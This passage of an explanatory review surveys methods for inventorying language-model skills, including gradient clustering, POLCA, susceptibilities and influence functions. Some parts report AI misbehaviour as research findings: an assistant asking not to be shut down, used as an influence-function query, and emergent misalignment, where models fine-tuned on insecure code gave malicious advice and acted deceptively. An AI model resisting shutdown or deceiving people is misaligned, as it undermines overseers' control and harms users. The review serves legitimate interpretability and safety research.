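| No groups (one add-on) | 48.1% | 47.6% | 28.4% |
| Random | 38.3% | 35.4% | 24.3% |
| Text embeddings | 53.3% | 53.1% | 32.9% |
| Compressed gradients | 56.2% | 52.4% | 41.8% |
| Full gradients (GradientSpace) | 59.1% | 54.7% | 46.8% |

Random groups made the model worse, so the gains in this experiment depend on what is in the groups. Full gradients did best throughout, but their lead over embeddings ranged from 14 points on MATH to less than 2 on GSM8K, where compressed gradients did slightly worse than embeddings. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of grouping, because the embedding method always used five clusters while GradientSpace chose its own number. GradientSpace's experts also started from an add-on that had already trained on part of the data, which helps performance.

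Across 500 pairs of sentences, similarity in meaning correlated weakly with similarity in gradients. On the mixed dataset, the gradient clusters crossed subject boundaries. One cluster combined programming words such as "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate", and another combined mathematics with code.

However, once the gradient clusters exist, a program can largely recognise their members from the wording. The router, which takes only the question as input, chose the right expert 99.4% of the time, and a simple comparison of embeddings was right 95.1% of the time. This undermines the idea that gradients reveal something invisible in the text. Gradients may still be needed to find the clusters in the first place, because texts can be grouped in many ways and gradients indicate which groupings matter to the model.

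*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) also found embeddings inadequate, on 50,000 reasoning examples. The researchers measured how distinct the clusters were with the silhouette score, which compares each example's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. A score below 0.25 conventionally means no substantial structure, and every setting they tried scored below 0.06. The method that worked better for them used the model's internal activity, which is a serious alternative to gradients because it can be recorded without computing them.

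*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) reports one of the few direct comparisons between a model's gradients and its activations. Lin's method compares examples by the gradients of the model's outputs instead of its loss, and extracts the main directions in which the examples vary. Lin tested it on Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using 1,024 short passages from children's stories. The test measured how well the directions detected 14 grammatical features, such as whether the next word was a noun. The gradient directions beat the main directions in the model's activations on 13 of the 14 features, by 0.007 to 0.080 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

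This advantage is modest and may partly reflect how sensitive gradients are to the output, since all 14 features describe the word the model was about to produce. Lin did not test a sparse autoencoder, which would have needed more data, or check whether changing the directions would change the model's behaviour.

In another of Lin's experiments, a small network learned to add numbers on a 29-hour clock, and its leading gradient directions closely matched the components of the known solution. But one set of matching directions was already present before training and came from the network's design and the structure of the data. Similar gradients alone therefore do not prove that a model has learned anything. Researchers could check a cluster by repeating the analysis on an untrained copy of the network.

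### Choosing the number of clusters

Michaud and colleagues say it is unclear in advance how many clusters to use, so they measured the slope of the cluster sizes across many cluster counts. Marks and colleagues chose the number that gave the most clusters with examples from more than one context. Sridharan and colleagues used the silhouette score to choose. On MATH, both that score and the experts' accuracy improved up to five clusters and then levelled off or fell slightly.

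These rules are sensible for their purposes, but none of them measures how many skills a model has. A model that can solve competition problems has more than five skills. In GradientSpace, using more clusters leaves each expert with fewer training examples, so the best number depends partly on the size of the dataset.

Some methods also limit how much clusters can differ in size. Li and colleagues split any cluster more than five times as large as the smallest one. This makes sense for training experts, but if skill frequencies follow a power law, the true groups should differ in size by far more than fivefold. Li and colleagues also report that their clusters stayed the same or similar when they changed the random seed. This is reassuring about the algorithm, but a stable grouping can still be wrong, as the cluster of "to" predictions illustrates.

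### What one cluster per token leaves out

In the worked example, about a quarter of the squared length of E's gradient lies in the parameters that continue sequences. With three groups, E is grouped with the examples of closing brackets, and the inventory omits that quarter. Most tokens in real text seem to involve several skills, so the inventory could leave out a lot. The problem is worst for a skill that rarely acts alone, because its examples may be scattered among the clusters of the skills it usually accompanies.

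One remedy is to describe each gradient as a mixture. Chrisman and colleagues developed a method that learns a set of directions in parameter space and rebuilds each sample's gradient from the few that contribute most. In the example, E would then count towards both sequences and brackets. They take the gradient of the difference between the model's output on one sample and its output on another chosen at random, so the gradient doesn't vanish when the model's answer is correct.

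The first test used a small network that compresses five inputs into two numbers and reconstructs them. The method recovered five directions, one for each input, and moving the parameters along one direction mainly changed the output for that input. The rebuilt gradients had an error of 19%, which the researchers attribute to interference between inputs that are active together. As in Rosser's Gradient Atoms, the analyst has to choose the number of directions, and one document can count towards several entries.

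### What sampling only successes leaves out

Michaud and colleagues used only tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, because a model that fails on a token may have no mechanism for it, and because they expected easy tokens to be more likely to depend on a single skill. Both reasons are sound, but the filter removes much of what an inventory should contain.

Many predictions can never pass the loss cutoff, however skilled the model is. If ten words would fit equally well at some point in a text, the best possible model gives each a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.3 nats. A skill that narrows thousands of possible words to those ten is valuable, but it would not show up in the sample. The cutoff therefore probably excludes much of the skill of choosing an argument or planning an explanation, because there are usually several good ways to continue.

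The filter also removes skills that the model has only partly learned, which are of particular interest to a developer who wants early warning of a capability. According to the same paper, near-zero losses are the most common, but most of the average loss comes from tokens the model predicts badly. QDG therefore samples from the tokens on which the model has least left to learn.

Because the 2023 procedure excludes copied phrases, an inventory made with it would also leave out most of the copying skill, which was the first to emerge in the study by Liu and colleagues.

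## Do methods that follow training or perturb the data find more?

Gradient clustering uses information from a single point in training. Two other families of methods use more. One tracks how the loss on each example changes during training, on the assumption that examples needing the same skill improve together. The other measures how parts of the network respond when a piece of data gets slightly more weight. Both have found patterns that simpler methods missed, and the second has produced 510 groups of tokens for one small language model. But almost all the patterns found so far involve grammar, punctuation or formatting.

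### Grouping examples by when the model learns them

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the first idea in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*. They used artificial puzzles in which five variables form a chain, which might start "a is 1, b is not a, c is b", and the model has to give the value of one of them. They treated each position in the chain as a separate skill, because finding the first variable takes one step and finding the fifth takes five.

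They trained a model with 125 million parameters ten times, each time on a different random mix of the five skills, and measured its loss on 500 puzzles at 120 points in each run. This gave each puzzle 1,200 losses, and clustering the puzzles by these losses matched 61.0% of them to the right skill. The best embedding method, which used the trained model's internal representation, matched 38.4%, and the other embeddings matched about 25%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

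This was easier than a real search because the researchers knew that there were five skills and built each training mix from the same skills they hoped to recover. Changing the mix makes a skill improve early in one run and late in another, which helps separate it from the others. Nobody can vary the mix this way when the skills are unknown. Even with this help, the method misplaced about two in five puzzles.

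### Splitting the loss by direction

An example that needs two skills has only one loss curve, which mixes improvements in both. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to separate these improvements with POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), which divides each change in loss among the directions in which the parameters moved.

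The two-parameter model from the first section shows why this helps. A training step on example A moved *w*₁ by 0.06 and *w*₂ by 0.02. The gradient for example C is (−2, 6), so the change in *w*₁ lowered C's loss by 0.12 and the change in *w*₂ raised it by 0.12. These effects cancel exactly, so C's loss curve is flat.

POLCA does this calculation for chosen directions in parameter space instead of for single parameters. For each direction,

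change in loss ≈ slope × distance moved + ½ × curvature × (distance moved)²

where the slope is the part of the example's gradient that lies along the direction. The second term allows for the slope changing during the step. To choose the directions, Kangaslahti and colleagues stop at regular intervals in training and find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, at right angles to all those already chosen. They drop any direction along which the average loss did not fall over the whole of training.

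Adding up the changes over time gives each example a separate curve for each direction. The researchers cluster these curves one direction at a time, leaving out tokens whose loss rose along that direction. Unlike in QDG, a token can therefore belong to several groups, as a polygenic token should.

The first test of POLCA used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. For each digit of the answer, the model must add two digits in the right position, and for some it must also carry a 1. Clustering ordinary loss curves recovers the position skills, because the curves differ clearly between positions, but it does not recover carrying. In the cluster with the largest share of carries, only 51.4% of the tokens involved one, which is hardly better than chance, because random sums carry into the tens or hundreds digit nearly half the time. In POLCA's best cluster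 the share was 97.3%, and that cluster contained about 74% of the carries among the tokens the algorithm had grouped.

However, the 97.3% comes from the best cluster across dozens of directions, and the researchers could identify that cluster only because they already knew which digits involved a carry. They also tuned the clustering settings on this task. Splitting the loss seems to matter more than the exact choice of directions, since random directions still gave a cluster with 90.2% carries. But random directions were much worse at revealing late learning. With POLCA's directions, 35.5% of clusters began their sharpest change after the average loss had levelled off, compared with 3.1% for random directions and none for ordinary loss curves.

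The researchers then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and applied POLCA to 12,600 tokens. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital". Along the same direction, the loss moved the opposite way on similar phrases that did not rename anything, such as items in a list. This fits the evidence that skills compete during training. Clustering ordinary loss curves revealed only one fairly simple skill, continuing a noun made of several tokens.

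These results can't show whether POLCA finds anything more abstract than grammar. The labelling program described clusters by parts of speech, and the researchers discarded directions it could not describe simply. They acknowledge that the discarded directions probably contain other interpretable skills.

POLCA also needs copies of the model saved throughout training, every 200 steps in the Wikipedia experiment. A developer could save them, but an outside evaluator who receives only the finished model could not use the method.

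### What a susceptibility measures

Computing susceptibilities requires only the finished model. The research organisation Timaeus developed them from the way physicists study a material, by disturbing it slightly and measuring its response. Here the disturbance is a small increase in the weight of one token in its context, and the response comes from one component of the network, usually an attention head, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

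Retraining the model for every token would be too slow, so *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a result from statistical physics to estimate the response from random variation around the trained model. The method starts at the trained parameters and takes many small steps. Each step moves the parameters towards lower loss, adds random noise and pulls them back towards the starting point. This produces a sample of nearby parameter settings, ideally ones that perform almost as well as the original.

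The susceptibility of a component to a token is then

χ = −Cov(rise in overall loss, loss on the token − average loss)

where only the component's own parameters vary when measuring the rise in overall loss. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. It equals the average of their products minus the product of their averages. Here is an invented example with three nearby settings of one attention head:

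| | Rise in overall loss | Token 1: loss above average | Token 2: loss above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Setting 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Setting 3 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| **Susceptibility** | | **−0.013** | **+0.013** |

Damaging the head hurts the prediction of token 1 more than that of the average token, so the head probably helps to predict token 1. The same damage makes token 2 easier to predict relative to the average token, so the head presumably makes token 2 less likely, perhaps by favouring a different word.

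Repeating this for every component gives each token a list of susceptibilities. For Pythia-14M, the list has 32 numbers, compared with about 14 million in a full gradient.

### Why tokens with similar explanations should cluster

Suppose that a token follows its context because of a few patterns in the language, such as "close an open bracket" or "end the sentence here". Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, show that its list of susceptibilities is then a weighted sum:

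susceptibilities of a token = Σ (strength of the pattern in this token × model's response to the pattern) − a constant

The strengths depend only on the text, and the responses depend only on the model. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their strengths are similar and so are their susceptibilities. If the model has not learned a distinction, its response to that distinction is close to zero, so the distinction does not separate tokens. An inventory needs this property because its groups should reflect what the model has learned, not every regularity in the text.

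Tokens that cluster together need not share a pattern, though, because two unrelated patterns might happen to produce similar responses in all 32 components. The formal definition of a pattern also relies on the true probability of every continuation of every text, which nobody knows, so the researchers have to infer the patterns from the clusters.

### From 16 attention heads to 510 clusters

Baker and colleagues began with a 3-million-parameter model that had 16 attention heads. Susceptibilities separated the heads that continue repeated sequences from the others.

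In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) mapped tokens by their susceptibilities at several points in a model's training. Different kinds of token gradually moved apart. The map also showed a separate group of spaces and line breaks that nobody had been looking for, which the researchers linked to a previously unnoticed mechanism for counting spaces. The overall layout was similar in four models trained from different random starts.

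Gordon and colleagues then studied Pythia-14M, using 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile (780,000 in total). They linked each token to the 45 others with the most similar susceptibilities. Starting from a random token, their algorithm looked for a surrounding group with many links inside it and few leading out. It rejected groups that had no clear boundary or fewer than 20 tokens, then repeated the search elsewhere.

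The algorithm found 510 clusters without anyone setting the number in advance, although the total depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size. The clusters averaged 976 tokens, so together they covered at most about 64% of the sample.

Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark italics are in different clusters, as are opening and closing quotation marks. Other clusters join different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. These groupings look like an improvement over the QDG clusters, most of which contained a single output token. But Gordon and colleagues did not run gradient clustering on the same tokens, and the two studies used different models and samples.

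A language model wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. They also read 30 examples from each of 12 clusters, some chosen at random. More than 90% of the examples fitted the theme in seven clusters, and fewer than 75% fitted in only one. A few entries in the full list have no useful description, including one labelled "Not clear".

To check that the sampling procedure mattered, the researchers repeated the analysis with plain random noise around the trained parameters. They still got 288 clusters, so the number of clusters alone is weak evidence that the method works. Better evidence is that the noise version did not separate opening from closing quotation marks.

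### How well the clusters match sparse autoencoder features

Gordon and colleagues also compared their clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. No autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so they used some trained on the larger Pythia-70M. They counted a cluster as matched if a feature was unusually active on at least 80% of the examples they checked from it. By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Almost all the matching features were active on less than 5% of examples from other clusters.

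This suggests that two different methods find many of the same patterns, but a match can be imprecise. A feature that responds to every "and" would match every cluster made up of "and", even if the word appears for different reasons in each cluster. In the published list, four clusters of "and" share one feature. Another feature matches five clusters with little in common, including "Let" at the start of a mathematics problem, part of a typesetting command, and a separator in email addresses from the company Enron.

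The 251 unmatched clusters are not necessarily wrong, either. Several autoencoder features usually respond to each token, while the clustering puts each token in at most one group, so the two methods may describe the same token by different patterns. The researchers warn against reading too much into the match rate.

### Larger models gave fewer clusters

The same study included five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers first took the 510 clusters from Pythia-14M and checked whether their members still had similar susceptibilities in the larger models. They did, far more than random groups of tokens. But this test could only confirm patterns that the smallest model already had. When the researchers clustered each larger model afresh, they found fewer groups:

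| Model size (parameters) | Clusters | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

The clusters may be real features of the data that models of many sizes learn. The clusters in the larger models were also highly coherent. Alternatively, the method may get worse as models grow. A model with 100 times as many parameters as Pythia-14M has surely learned more, yet its inventory was half as long, and most of the patterns in the larger models' inventories also appeared in the smallest model's.

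Both readings can be true. Gordon and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to sample, that distances between longer lists are noisier, and that responses to many more patterns may blur the groups together. They took 400 samples from every model. The cluster counts therefore reflect the method more than the number of skills each model has.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) provides independent evidence of a sampling problem, using a related measure in Pythia-1B. With standard settings, the sampler moved each parameter by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the original model. When the pull toward the original parameters was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected little except that pull. Gordon and colleagues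 used a modified sampler, so the problem may be less serious in their work, but it needs checking before anyone relies on these inventories for large models.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether sensitivity to parameter changes reveals what a component does. They first intervened directly on Pythia-1B's components to identify the ones it uses to match brackets. Changes in a component's sensitivity during training had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in its effect on the task, but much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model.

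Ji and colleagues cite work from 2026 that applied this family of measures to larger models, namely Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers during training.

### Comparing examples directly

Another method from the same group of researchers doesn't use components. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) sample nearby parameter settings in much the same way, then measure the covariance between the losses on two examples. If the same small changes to the model raise the loss on both examples, the model probably handles the two examples in similar ways.

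For very small changes, this is close to comparing gradients, because each gradient predicts how its example's loss will respond. The loss kernel also includes somewhat larger changes, where that prediction fails, and gives more weight to changes that keep the overall loss low. It generalises Bayesian influence functions, which researchers use for training data attribution.

The first test used a small network trained to do addition and division modulo 97. The two operations formed separate clusters, and a third, smaller cluster contained the trivial cases where the number being divided was zero. The second test compared 10,000 photographs using an image-recognition network. Animals separated from objects, and dogs, birds and insects formed their own regions, roughly as in a standard hierarchy of word meanings. These results are encouraging, but neither network was a language model trained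 on ordinary text.

### What the inventories list

The Pythia-14M inventory is the best example of what these methods can currently produce. Its main categories contain entries such as these:

| Category | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Grammar | "However", "Thus" or "Therefore" at the start of a sentence |
| Mathematics | A single-digit number after a minus sign |
| Code | "if (" at the start of a conditional statement |
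| Formatting | Eight spaces of indentation after a line break |
| Fixed phrases | "States" after "United" |
| Other | "Court" after words such as "Supreme" and "District" |

Gordon and colleagues describe even their most abstract clusters as "still quite low-level". Some entries are very narrow, such as the number 16 in the name of one family of programming functions. No one would have written a test for that, so the method does find skills that tests would miss, but not ones that a safety team needs to know about.

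The list also depends on which text is used. More than 100 of the 510 labels mention a collection of computer-generated mathematics questions, which supplied only one-thirteenth of the tokens. These questions repeat the same few formats, so they easily form tight clusters. Reasoning that appears in many different wordings would be much harder to find this way.

The researchers did find links between clusters. For example, in web pages, separate clusters cover a tag's opening bracket, its name, its attributes and the matching closing tag. Together they describe a procedure that no single cluster captures, which is a step towards the network of linked skills that an inventory may need. But the links, like the clusters, concern the page's form, not its content.

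A model with 14 million parameters could not carry out a cyberattack or plan an experiment, so it unsurprisingly has no dangerous entries. Gordon and colleagues hope for more abstract clusters in larger models, and point out that sparse autoencoder features became much more abstract when researchers moved from a one-layer model to a large commercial one. But so far the clusters from Pythia-1.4B mostly repeat the familiar patterns.

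A larger model may not be enough, because each entry describes the prediction of a single token. Finding and exploiting a security flaw takes thousands of tokens, most of which are ordinary words and code. The inventory could list the syntax of every line in an attack and still have no entry for recognising the flaw.

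## What can influence functions say about where a capability came from?

Influence functions can estimate how much each training document contributed to a whole answer, not just a single token, so they can be applied to capabilities such as solving an equation or giving medical advice. Researchers have used them to trace arithmetic, social reasoning and harmful advice to particular kinds of training text.

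### Giving one example more weight

The direct way to measure a document's contribution is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the two models. This is far too slow for millions of documents, so an influence function estimates the result from the trained model alone. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and *J*(θ) for its average loss over *N* training examples. Ideally, training finds the θ that makes *J*(θ) as small as possible. Now give one example, *z*, a small extra weight ε. The best parameters become

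θ(ε) = the θ that minimises *J*(θ) + ε × *L*(*z*, θ)

where *L*(*z*, θ) is the loss on *z*. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇*J*(θ(ε)) + ε × ∇*L*(*z*, θ(ε)) = 0

This is true for every small ε, so the left-hand side stays at zero as ε changes. Differentiating it with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

*H* × dθ/dε + ∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0

where *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of *J*. The parameters therefore move at the rate dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ).

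Researchers usually want to know how some output changes, not how the parameters do. Call that output *f*. It might be the log-probability of a particular answer. By the chain rule,

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ) · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

The influence of a training example *z* is minus the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the gradient for *z*. Multiplying it by 1/*N* estimates the effect of adding another copy of *z* to the training data, and multiplying by −1/*N* estimates the effect of removing *z*.

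For example, suppose we fit a one-parameter model to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. The loss on each number is the squared error, so the best estimate is the mean, 3. The Hessian is 2, because the second derivative of a squared error is 2. The gradient for the 6 is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6, so its influence on the estimate is −(−6) / 2 = 3. Removing the 6 changes its weight in the average loss by −1/4, which should move the estimate by −0.75, from 3 to 2.25, whereas refitting to 1, 2 and 3 gives 2.

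| Number | Gradient | Influence on the estimate | Predicted estimate without it | True estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | −6 | 3 | 2.25 | 2 |

The prediction is too small because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset. Without the 6, the loss has a slope of 1.5 at the old estimate. The formula divides this slope by the old curvature, 2, and predicts a move of 0.75. But with only three of the four numbers left, the true curvature is 1.5, so the estimate moves by 1. With a million examples, removing one would barely change the curvature, and this error would almost disappear. The formula still ranks the four numbers correctly, and attribution studies mostly use the ranking.

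Suppose the query is a new number, 4, and the researcher wants to know why the model does fairly well on it. The loss on it is 1 and its gradient is −2. The influence of the 6 on that loss is −(−2) × (1/2) × (−6) = −6, so the 6 helped. Removing it should raise the loss by about 1.5.

### What the Hessian does, and how EK-FAC approximates it

The Hessian measures how sharply the training loss rises as each parameter moves away from its trained value. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and an example has the gradient (−1, −1). The gradient is the same size for both parameters, but the inverse Hessian converts it into movements of 0.1 and 10. The first parameter moves less because changing it would raise the loss on many other examples, while changing the second would raise it on few. A method that compares only gradients does not account for this difference.

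A full Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which makes two main simplifications.

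EK-FAC first treats the layers as independent, which leaves one smaller table for each layer. It then splits the gradient for each connection into the sending neuron's activity and the receiving neuron's error signal. If these vary independently, two small tables can replace the layer's large one. One describes how the sending neurons' activities vary together, and the other describes how the error signals vary together. For a layer connecting 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others, this replaces a trillion entries with two million. The "eigenvalue correction" keeps the main directions that these two tables imply but remeasures the curvature along each one, which takes another million numbers.

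Large models also break the derivation's assumption that training ends at a unique minimum of the loss. Developers normally stop training earlier, and many different parameter settings may fit the data equally well, so the Hessian may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues replace it with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. The result estimates how the model would change if it trained a little more on one example while staying close to its present parameters and outputs, rather than how it would change under full retraining.

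Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss strongly nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits. If a capability appeared suddenly when such a circuit formed, the documents that triggered it might get low influence scores.

### The first results from large language models

Before 2023, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to was an image model with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues studied four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In most of their experiments, they searched at least 10 million 512-token passages from the training data.

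In the smaller models, the most influential passages often just shared words with the query. In the largest, they were more often related in meaning:

| Query | Influential passage, 810 million parameters | Influential passage, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant asks not to be shut down | American bishops after the Revolution, with the word "existing" | A spaceship's computer, Hal, wants its crew to stay |
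| A word problem about selling clips | A lawsuit over clips in an elevator accident | A calculation of the average number of friends in a group |
| A search algorithm with obscured variable names | Text that repeats A, B and C | The same algorithm in another programming language |

Grosse and colleagues selected these examples, and some were not at the very top of the rankings. They also excluded passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, since these usually looked irrelevant. So the table illustrates a trend but does not measure how reliable the rankings are.

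In a more systematic test, the researchers took the ten most influential English passages for two queries and translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew with model size, which suggests that larger models store more of what they learn in a form that does not depend on language.

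No single document accounted for an answer. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The researchers plotted scores for eight queries in the 52-billion-parameter model, and no passage reached 1, the score at which one more copy of a passage would make the answer about 2.7 times as likely. Removing a few documents would therefore probably not remove the behaviour.

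Surprisingly, a passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For a prompt about the first US president, a sentence that names the office before George Washington could help, but one that names Washington first would have almost no effect. Knowledge that looks like a single skill to a human reader may therefore come from different training passages for each direction.

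The study also found that role-playing answers drew mainly on descriptions of similar behaviour. The researchers take this as evidence of imitation, not sophisticated planning. But they computed the influence scores on smaller models that had only been pretrained, not on the fine-tuned assistant that gave the answers. Such scores can help explain why the assistant could give an answer, but not why fine-tuning led it to choose that answer.

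### Procedures, not stored answers

A model that solves a problem may have learned a general method or may have seen the answer, and this difference affects how an inventory should describe the skill. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC to look for this difference in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

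They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or linear equations. They then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, it appeared there in only two cases for the smaller model and none for the larger, even though the answers were in the data. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the collection found documents that contained steps of the solution but did not rank in the top 500.

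The influential documents tended to show how to do the task. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions with the larger model and for 16 with the smaller one. Code was also overrepresented. StackExchange, a collection of programming and technical forums, supplied about ten times as many highly influential documents as expected from its share of the data.

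Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence slope questions with different numbers. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap. The researchers checked whether similar wording could explain the pattern by using control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. The correlation mostly vanished on these controls, though some of the original overlap seemed to come from the formatting of the solutions.

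Another possible explanation is that the sample missed rare documents that contain the answers, since its 5 million documents contain 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the models' training data. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the overlap between questions supports their view. However, their conclusion covers only a few elementary kinds of mathematics.

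If this extends to dangerous capabilities, a developer who removes documents with explicit instructions for a harmful task might leave the model able to work out the instructions from general procedures. Influence scores could also help interpret a good test result, such as Astra's on ExploitBench, where the flaws might have been in the training data. If the documents that most influenced a successful attack described other flaws, that would be some evidence of a general skill.

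### From single documents to a map of the data

The overlap between slope questions suggests a way to compare capabilities, since two tests that draw on the same documents may depend on the same skills. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to whole benchmarks in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. They studied OLMo3-7B, an open model whose training data are public.

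Scores for single documents were too noisy to interpret, so the researchers averaged them over groups. They sorted web documents into 24 topics, such as literature or software, and 24 formats, such as news article or customer support, giving 576 combinations. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each combination, totaling 5,678,621 documents and about 10.5 billion tokens.

The four benchmarks separated subject matter from reasoning. SocialIQA and ARC-Challenge test reasoning, the first about social situations and the second about science. The social science and STEM parts of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, mainly test knowledge of those subjects. For each benchmark question, the researchers computed a gradient using the instruction-following version of the model. They then used TrackStar, a variant of influence functions, to compare it with document gradients from the base model.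 They averaged the scores to get a profile of 576 numbers for each benchmark.

SocialIQA, which tests social reasoning, drew on different data from the other three benchmarks, even the one about the social sciences. Matlin and colleagues found that its profile had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.22 with the other three profiles, which had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. The other three benchmarks drew most strongly on documentation, while SocialIQA drew on customer support, lists of common questions, and question-and-answer forums.

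The most extreme group combined the topic of literature with the format of customer support. Its score was 16.0 standard deviations above the average group for SocialIQA, but 7.3 below average for MMLU Social Sciences, 5.8 below for MMLU STEM and 1.9 below for ARC-Challenge. These documents are short, averaging 245 words, and contain a lot of dialogue and words like "I" and "you".

The model may have learned about people from conversations, but the result could also be partly due to style. Gradients can reflect style as well as skill, and the other benchmarks, unlike SocialIQA, resemble school or university exams. A story-like style alone cannot explain the result, though, because the researchers found that creative writing was close to neutral. The sign of a group's score can also depend on the analysis. When the researchers took into account which questions the model answered correctly,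 the same literature group became strongly positive for ARC-Challenge.

To test whether the influential documents mattered, Matlin and colleagues made the model forget some of them through further training. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the project's data page, reports that for each topic, one copy of the model unlearned the 200 documents with the highest influence on a benchmark, and another unlearned 1,000 random documents from the same topic. The researchers repeated this with three random seeds, which gave 72 comparisons per benchmark.

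| Benchmark | Extra loss of accuracy from forgetting influential documents (median, percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The SocialIQA result is good evidence that the method found documents that matter for that benchmark, especially because the random sets were five times as large. But 1.6 points is a small effect, and the check gave weak or no support for the other three benchmarks. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage than forgetting the ones the method found. Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for training without the documents, because it changes a model that has already learned from them.

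Matlin and colleagues repeated the unlearning test on two other models with public training data and again found selective damage. But the maps differed between models, so a developer could not assume that one model's map applied to another.

### Using a concept as the query

An influence function needs a query gradient, which is usually computed from one particular answer. As a result, the method can match the answer's wording instead of its meaning. For instance, if an answer that encourages violent revenge also mentions privacy law, documents about privacy law may rank highly.

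*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer with a concept. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of activity values. Researchers can often find a direction in this list that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or flattery. The direction may come from a simple classifier trained on the activity, or from a feature of a sparse autoencoder. Multiplying each activity value by the matching entry of the direction and summing the products gives a score for how strongly the trait is present.

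Concept Influence uses the gradient of this score as the query gradient and leaves the rest of the formula almost unchanged. It estimates which documents made the trait stronger, rather than which ones made certain words more likely.

In the revenge example, Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by the autoencoder features active in them. The most influential groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and food under an ordinary influence function, but slavery, conspiracy theories and crime when the concept was the query. The comparison covers only one answer, but it shows what using the concept as the query is meant to achieve.

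### Tracing emergent misalignment

The main test of Concept Influence involved emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the original 2025 finding that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give malicious advice and act deceptively on unrelated subjects. Models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not.

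This is a natural case for attribution because the cause looks so different from the effect. A reader who saw only the malicious advice would have little reason to suspect that programming exercises had caused it.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained offensive opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code, or mistakes in school mathematics. They scored every training example, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and trained again. A separate model then rated how "evil" the answers were, from 0 to 100.

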